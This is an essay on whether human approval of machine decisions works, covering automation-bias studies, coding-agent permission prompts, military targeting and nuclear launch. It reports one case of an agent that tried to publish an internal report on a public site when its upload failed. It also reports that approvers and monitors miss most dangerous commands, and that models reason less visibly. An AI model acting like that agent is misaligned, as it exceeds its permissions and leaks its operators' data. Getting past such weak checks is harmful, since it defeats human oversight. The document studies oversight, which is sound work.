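The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The aided students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors and mishandled about 5 of the 88 events on which it was right, so their own attention added less than one correct response per 100 events. An approver is only worth having if they improve on what the machine would do alone, so this result should worry anyone designing an approval step more than the 41 percent does.

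The subjects were undergraduates earning course credit, but professionals have done no better in some tests. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, according to Aviation Today. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions also tended to remember expected cues that had not been present. A reason that an approver types after clicking is therefore weak evidence of what they checked.

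### Newer tests with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting with a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

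People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, their measure counts changes towards the right answer and changes towards the wrong one equally. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve therefore shows who listens to an AI system, which isn't quite the same as who gets misled by one.

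*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time the analysis separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but this description hardly affected how often the civilians changed theirs.

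Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the larger problem. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials in the comparison is about the same as the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct answer in those rounds did not reject the advice.

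The people identifying aircraft were misled much less often than the students in 1999, who followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. The order of events probably explains some of the gap, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the students saw the aid's instruction first, with their hands busy. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, so the gap doesn't show that people have become harder to mislead. The newer design also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

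### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Coding agents now provide some of the largest records of people approving a machine's proposals. Anthropic built its agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running commands. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex.

Approvers may well be catching the dangerous requests, but the approval rate can't show whether they are. Suppose 3 percent of requests are dangerous. An approver who rejects only those approves 97 percent of requests. An approver who rejects 3 percent of requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about 3 percent of the dangerous ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests they should have rejected.

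Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests by planting some. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the software changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

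The fall from 17 to 5 percent is good evidence that people check less carefully after a stream of requests, unless the hastier testers also had the longer sessions. But five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default.

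The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had stopped six of the 116 it let through. If that pattern held elsewhere, a person reviewing commands after the automated check would catch about 5 percent of those it missed. They might do better with only a few requests a day, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

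People who receive too many requests also find ways to stop receiving them. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they pre-authorised almost any command.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each step. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent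 was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These reasons mostly concern steering the work rather than preventing harm. The differences may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked it enough to continue.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must come from users wanting something else, not from concern about danger, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. An organisation could therefore ask for approval of the plan and drop most requests about individual steps.

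Approving a plan in advance does not cover steps the agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would never have seen that step. Plan approval needs a separate barrier that stops the agent when it departs from the plan, as the automated check did in this case.

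### Too little time, too little information

If a careful review takes four minutes, one person can do 105 in a seven-hour day without a break. If 400 requests arrive that day, the same person has 63 seconds for each, and will either leave most of them unreviewed or stop reviewing carefully. Managers will usually notice the backlog but not the careless reviews. Demand for review is growing quickly in some fields. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI now generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which its engineers then approve.

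More time doesn't help an approver who lacks the evidence. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that attributed a fabricated quote to a federal court judgment. This came out only after a university researcher alerted the media. As with the invented reference in a scientific paper, little in the report itself would have shown that the quote was fake.

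Approvers often rely on the system's own explanation for a proposed action. That explanation is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Bainbridge's ironies

An approver with plenty of time and good evidence may still not know what a right answer looks like. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control.

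Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and conditions are likely to be abnormal at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The first generation of operators can rely for a while on what they learned from doing the job by hand, but their successors never learned it.

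Bainbridge pointed out that if a machine does a job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell whether a particular decision is right, only whether it looks acceptable. She added that even a motivated person can't closely watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

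*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues mostly from experience and offers few measurements. Its claim about checking matters most for tasks such as identifying aircraft, where checking an answer takes much the same skill as producing it. For these tasks, the paper recommends scheduling practice without the machine and regularly measuring how many errors the reviewer catches unaided. This takes working hours, and an organisation that automated the task to save those hours will be inclined to skip it.

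### Blame without power

Organisations sometimes keep an approver mainly to have a name on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The approver takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do, while public accounts focused on their errors.

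One can reply that the pilots did make serious errors, and that treating every operator as a victim of the system would excuse real carelessness. Holding people responsible is also supposed to make them careful, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this came from a later analysis of the same data, and conscientious pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. The study gives little reason to expect that adding a signature line will improve checking.

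It is fair to hold approvers to account for a careless approval if they can ask for more evidence, refuse without harming their own prospects, and stop the system. An approver who is reprimanded for every delay has in effect been told to approve. The log should keep a copy of what was on the screen and a record of how long the approver had to decide, so that a later inquiry can judge the decision they faced.

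### Designing the request

The approver should be able to do the task, or at least verify it, without the machine's help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that they should not belong to the team that builds or runs the system. Seniority is a poor substitute for either, since senior people tend to have the least time. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Some of those changes were improvements, but the pattern fits the common-sense view that people who can do a task rely less on advice.

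The wording of an approval request matters as much as who reads it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a level of autonomy at which a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. An approver can check almost nothing in a request to "update customer record", but knows what to check when the request is to change the account into which a named customer's money is paid, with the old and new account numbers and the customer's letter attached.

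Designers can also require approvers to form their own answer before seeing the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to do this relied less on the machine's answer. The method suits tasks such as identifying an aircraft or making a diagnosis, where the approver can look at the same evidence as the machine. It works less well when the approver must judge the proposal itself, such as a computer command. In that case, the approver could say what the command will do before seeing the agent's description. Both versions take longer, so they are best kept for a few important decisions.

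A second approver helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each catches 65 percent of errors and they miss different ones at random, together they catch about 88 percent, because both miss only 0.35 × 0.35 of them. If they always miss the same errors, the pair still catches only 65 percent and takes twice as much staff time. Skitka compared equal numbers of pairs and single people in another experiment, with 144 students, and the pairs made just as many errors. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a real second approver perhaps has other work. Two approvers are more likely to miss different errors if they decide separately and look at different evidence.

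The same experiment tested simpler remedies. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no effect, and telling people that they must verify made no significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of automation error helped. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, though they missed just as many unannounced events as the students with ordinary training.

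The log should record unanswered requests as unanswered, whatever default the organisation has chosen for them. Otherwise, a system that proceeds after a countdown can fill its records with approvals that no one gave. An approval should also lapse when conditions change. If an operator agrees at 9:00 to open a valve and the system doesn't open it until 9:40, opening it may no longer be safe. Someone also has to be available to answer requests. Claude Code's automated check returns to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so an overnight run that reached either limit would presumably wait until morning.

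### Measuring whether approvers catch errors

Response time is the easiest measure of whether approvers read what they approve. If someone approves a page of text in two seconds, they haven't read it. A long response time is much weaker evidence that they have, because they may have been doing something else. It is useful to compare the fastest tenth of response times with the time a careful reviewer needs.

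Rejection and editing rates are only informative alongside the machine's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing them with that error rate, since an approver who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would reject an institution's claim about how much autonomy its agent has as false if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Neither rate should become a target, because an approver who must reject 3 percent of requests can do so without reading any of them. Edits are a little harder to fake, but most software counts a changed comma as an edit.

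An organisation can directly measure how often approvers catch errors by planting wrong proposals in the ordinary queue. The software blocks each planted proposal whatever the approver decides, and the approver learns soon afterwards whether they caught it.

Suppose an organisation plants 200 errors over some months and the approvers catch 130. The estimated catch rate is d = 130/200 = 0.65. An approximate 95 percent range is

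d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

With n = 200, the square root is 0.034, so the range runs from about 0.58 to 0.72. If the organisation had planted only 20 errors and its approvers had caught 13, the estimate would still be 0.65, but the range would run from 0.44 to 0.86, which is too wide to support most decisions. In the earlier expected-cost example, the approver had to catch about 6 percent of errors to justify approval. Even 0.58 is well above that threshold, but the 5 percent that Anthropic's testers caught late in their sessions is below it.

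An average catch rate can hide large differences. The approvers might have caught 80 of 100 errors planted in the morning but only 50 of 100 planted in the afternoon. The formula also assumes that the 200 results are independent, so if a few approvers catch nearly everything and others almost nothing, the true range is wider than the calculated one.

If one request in a hundred is a planted test, collecting 200 results takes 20,000 requests, or nearly two years at 1,000 a month. For rare decisions, the organisation has to run drills in a simulator, where people know they are being tested.

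The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. To find out, an independent reviewer can recheck a random sample of past proposals, including those the approvers let through. Suppose the reviewer finds 40 of the machine's own errors, and the approvers had missed 28 of them. That is a miss rate of 70 percent, twice the 35 percent for planted errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a ratio of this kind to measure whether a checker and a machine share blind spots, but a high ratio could equally mean that the planted errors were too obvious. In either case, the organisation should assume that its approvers catch closer to 30 percent of the machine's errors than 65 percent.

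Planting errors probably also changes how approvers behave. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Approvers who know that some requests are plants have a reason to keep reading. That is useful, but it means the measured rate may not hold if the organisation stops planting errors. The rate will also mean little if managers punish individuals for missed plants, because colleagues will start warning each other.

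### When the requirement protects a bad system

Measuring the catch rate addresses only part of the argument in policy scholar Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those used to assess benefit claims or defendants. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it does harm by making flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can tell critics that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official if the decision is bad. Where the law bans "solely" automated decisions, a system may be legal even if the official approves its decisions without paying attention.

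Green would require the agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan before the agency adopts it.

Defenders of human oversight can say that Green is too pessimistic about people's abilities. The cadets resisted wrong advice more than 90 percent of the time, and the design of the request clearly makes some difference. Green can accept this, since he asks for evidence and planted errors are one way to supply it. He would find it harder to accept the argument that agencies will keep using flawed systems anyway, so removing the official removes the last chance of catching a mistake. This is sometimes true, but it supports keeping a weak check while someone fixes or withdraws the system, and agencies seldom present it that way.

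Planted errors can't address Green's concern about the rule itself. If an agency's algorithm cuts off benefits under an unfair rule, an approver who catches every departure from the rule will still enforce an unfair rule. Only someone with authority over the rule can correct that, which is why Green wants the decision made publicly and in advance. His remedy could also become a formality. If a review board approves nearly every system, the systems may be good or the board may not be examining them. Its approval rate can't show which, just as it can't for users of Claude Code.

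## Weapons, targeting and nuclear launch

Armed forces were deciding which tasks need a person's approval long before the question came up for office software, and their rules vary by weapon. A missile defence battery may fire by itself, while people usually approve each target in a planned air strike. Much of that difference comes from how little time missile defence leaves for a decision. No machine may order an American nuclear launch, and that rule is meant to hold even if a machine could decide quickly and well.

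### Switching modes under missile attack

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot missile battery recommends a shot but fires only if an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires at any radar track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

When the target is a ballistic missile, even a veto is hard to use. A short-range missile comes down at about a kilometre a second, so sign-off fails the time-budget test or comes close. Aircraft are slower, and many more of them are friendly, so crews have more time and more reason to check them. The sensible arrangement is to fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for all other targets, but this depends on the system telling the two apart.

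American warships with the Aegis combat system use pre-authorisation, which Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018). Before a threat appears, the crew write rules called doctrine statements, which use features such as speed, height and range to specify which tracks the ship may engage automatically. The captain can debate the limits with the crew in advance, and can activate a strict rule in a crowded strait and a looser one in the open ocean.

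### What the Patriot crews could have known

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. A person decided to fire. The UK Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004, which give an unusually clear account of the information the Patriot crew had.

The symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited view of what other units could see.

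Almost everything the crew could check therefore matched the wrong label. The board faulted the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types in use around the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to its base. It thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq alone. The crew's training had also covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

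The board identified one alternative for the crew, which was to wait. The Tornado's path was about to change, and the system would probably then have reclassified it. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may not survive. It is hard to blame this crew for following their training when they had one minute to act.

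Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the unit kept its launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that they could not fire automatically. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. In his account, one battery's computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready, before the officer had decided whether to fire.

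The two accidents happened under different arrangements, which suggests that choosing the right mode is not enough to prevent them. In the first, a person approved the shot based on false information. In the second, the unit kept its launchers on standby as an improvised form of sign-off, but an order that sounded like a precaution removed that check.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in January 2005. The board named three weaknesses: electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, air defence units lacked a shared picture of the sky, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

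If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the tracks labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that there were actually millions of opportunities for a mistake, because many batteries could see the same aircraft. An operator who knows only that the software almost always labels friendly aircraft correctly will trust a missile label far too much.

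The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training to make this possible. The software, displays and training matter more, because a crew with the same display and the same minute to decide would probably have fired at the Tornado however much formal control they had.

People can make the wrong decision even with more time and better data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain believed them. Stress and expectation had distorted the information before it reached him. According to the Pentagon's review of the investigation, he decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat.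 The Patriot cases suggest giving people more control, but this one is a reason to doubt that human control is enough.

Air and missile defence needs human approval mainly for a technical reason, a lack of information. Navies and armies accept automatic fire at incoming missiles, so they have no firm principle against it. They require human approval for shots at aircraft because neither the software nor the crew can always tell whose aircraft it is. A reliable identification signal and a shared air picture would do more to change that than better software. Some institutional reluctance also remains, since officers who remember 2003 have reason to distrust the software's label for an aircraft, and will probably keep distrusting it for some time after engineers improve it.

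### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American policy does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The update left its core unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

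A commander can exercise judgment well before a strike. Suppose a commander launches a drone to search a square of desert, five kilometres on each side, for half an hour and attack any air defence radar of a certain type. The commander has decided where, when and against what to use force, but nobody approves the attack on the particular radar the drone finds or checks whether a family has camped beside it. The directive can accept this arrangement, called pre-authorisation. It also requires such weapons to complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

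Defenders of the directive's word "appropriate" say that no single level of human involvement could suit both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles, and they are right. But a commander, a designer and a court could each read the word differently. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people also often confuse the directive's categories, and that the Pentagon should tighten their definitions without starting again.

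The categories matter because they decide which weapons senior officials must review.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile | Which target, or group of targets, to attack | No |
| Autonomous and supervised, defending a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | No |
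| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | When and where to use it | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons, including any that would select people as targets | When and where to use it, and within what limits | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

Three officials must approve a weapon in the last row before development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers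 to the defence committees of Congress, stating the weapon, the reason and how long the waiver should last.

Senior officials therefore approve a kind of weapon, not each use of it, and they have time to think. Their review can catch a classification rule that is too broad, which the Patriot crew could not do in a minute. But reviewers see only how the weapon performs in tests, so they can't catch a mistake about a particular vehicle on a road.

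The Pentagon itself sometimes describes the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The statement is therefore accurate only if the loop includes the decision to activate the weapon, and it will mislead anyone who takes "in the loop" to mean that a human approves each strike.

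The directive's text may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days, by early September. The memorandum aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risk to American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A two-year review can leave soldiers without a defence they need now, but a weapon that reaches them too early may shoot at them, as Patriot did. Anyone applying the directive will need to check which version is in force.

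### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, and a program that sorts through imagery and intercepted messages and proposes buildings to bomb is not a weapon, because a person and an ordinary missile carry out the strike. The missile counts as semi-autonomous at most, so the directive's senior review doesn't apply, even if the software effectively chose the target and a person did so only formally.

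Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House version of the 2027 defence bill that would require guidelines for AI systems that support, recommend or materially influence decisions about using force. The provision lists planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks. This list describes where AI already affects who gets killed better than a definition of an autonomous weapon does.

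The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, has made the question urgent. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, even when a person takes the final step (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They said AI is taking on a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which shortens the time in which anyone can intervene.

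American forces attacked Iran, with a destroyer firing Tomahawk missiles on 28 February, and a strike on an Iranian school killed people. Military Times reported in March that the school strike had raised concerns about the Pentagon's push to use AI in targeting. The claim that AI caused the error remains an allegation. An old map, a wrong coordinate, a faulty missile or a person's misjudgment can cause a bad strike with or without software, so the deaths alone don't show that a program proposed the school as a target or that a person approved it without checking it properly. The witnesses warned more generally that human approval may fail when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them, which could be true whatever caused the school strike.

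To settle the allegation, investigators would need the record of that decision, showing whether software proposed the building, what information it used, how old that information was, what the approver saw, and how long the approver had to decide. If the approver saw a recent image of a playground and approved the strike anyway, the human check failed. If the screen showed a military building from an old database, the approver was in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

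In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported on how Israel approved targets in its war in Gaza. It interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, and some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check every target independently. Outsiders can't tell who is right from anonymous testimony and an official denial. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about whether that person examined them, so settling the dispute would take evidence of the examination as well as the approval.

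In response to such worries, the Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. This is the right rule for assigning blame, and it keeps commanders from blaming the computer. But it doesn't give the operator more time, more evidence or protection against automation bias.

There are both technical and institutional reasons for having a person approve targets. Software can count vehicles in an image, but the law of war also requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That judgment depends on the commander's plans and on facts that may not be in any database, such as a wedding that afternoon. Better data could reduce part of this problem. The institutional reason is that the law applies to people, who can be tried for their decisions. Some people also hold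 that a machine should never choose whom to kill, however accurate it is. Approval by a tired officer at the end of a long list does little to address any of these concerns.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 shows how easily an argument about reliability can be confused with one about principle. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. In February and March the Pentagon took actions against the company that Liang describes as unprecedented coercion, including designating it a risk to the military's supply chain.

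In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He added that such weapons would need oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

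This argument rests on a technical limit. It implies that the company would drop most or all of its objection once the systems worked and the safeguards were in place. The company's other line in the same contract was against mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would strengthen that objection, because it would make surveillance more effective. People who praised or attacked Anthropic for refusing on principle to build autonomous weapons had misread the part of its statement about weapons.

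The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The two sides disagreed about who decides when the technology is ready for a machine to choose targets alone. On their face, their statements show little disagreement about the weapons themselves. Neither side said that a machine should do this now or that it never should. The Pentagon argued, as a principle of government, that elected officials and the officers under them answer for the use of force and a supplier doesn't. Many people who distrust autonomous weapons would accept that argument in other cases, since few would want an ammunition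 maker to choose which battles its customers may fight.

Anthropic could reply that a manufacturer knows its product's faults, and that an engineer who refuses to certify a part for a use in which it would fail is not making policy. That reply is strong as long as the dispute is about reliability, though it would have been stronger if the company had named a test result that would change its mind. The Pentagon's position also has a gap, because "any lawful use" includes whatever the law doesn't forbid, and American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The department said it did not want them, but the same secretary or a later one could decide otherwise.

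The June memorandum settled part of the question in the government's favour. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the memorandum urges closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. This rule is reasonable because a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery has to persuade the military to stop using the model.

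### Keeping nuclear launch with people

American policy calls for human control over nuclear launch, without reference to how well a machine performs. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

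The joint statement with China mattered politically because it was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it was only one sentence and included no way to check compliance. Compliance would be harder to verify than a missile count, because nobody can inspect another country's command software closely enough to rule out an automatic launch, and no government would allow such an inspection.

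One technical argument for the rule is that nobody could show that a machine decides well about nuclear war, because there are no past cases to test it on and simulations contain only the crises their designers imagined. Warning systems have also failed. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The system had probably misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

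People who favour human control often cite Petrov. His case is good evidence that a person can bring knowledge the system lacks, but weaker evidence that people generally will. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even that the warning was real, and a different officer might have passed it up. The *Vincennes* case shows how a crew can convince itself to make an attack that its instruments don't support.

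The rule that people must make launch decisions doesn't depend only on machines being unreliable, and none of the commitments to it is conditional on that. Even if everyone agreed that a system would make fewer mistakes than any president, most supporters of the rule would still object to letting it start a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, because nobody would have chosen the war and nobody would answer for it. The main reason for keeping launch decisions with people is therefore institutional, and progress in AI can weaken only the secondary, technical reason.

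The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for automating the nuclear response in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019). They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, or kill the president first, and that an enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack. They proposed an automated system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. This is a form of pre-authorisation, and the reasoning would be hard to fault if the decision had to come within minutes.

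A decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons usually leaves time for human approval. The United States keeps submarines with nuclear missiles hidden at sea, where a first strike is unlikely to find them all, so a president can wait for hours and still retaliate. Time is short mainly when a government wants to launch its land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A government can gain time by changing its plans and forces, which a Patriot air-defense crew can't do. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system known as the Dead Hand, appears to have kept officers in a bunker to carry out the final launch.

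### The case for a law

Supporters of a statute argue that it is needed even if nobody intends to hand the launch decision to a machine, because a posture review binds only the administration that wrote it, and a joint statement by two leaders binds neither country once they leave office. The 2025 act states a policy without forbidding anything. A ban would restrict little that anyone now wants to do, and it would be much harder to pass once somebody wanted to break it. It would also strengthen the United States' position when it asks China or Russia for the same promise. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues more broadly for limits on military AI in the 2027 defence bill.

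Opponents argue that a law would bind the United States while its rivals' promises could not be checked. They also argue that it would rule out an automated response even if the threat changed so much that deterrence depended on one. Some would add that Congress should not tell the commander in chief how to command. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a ban of this kind protects the president's decision and only stops a machine from making it.

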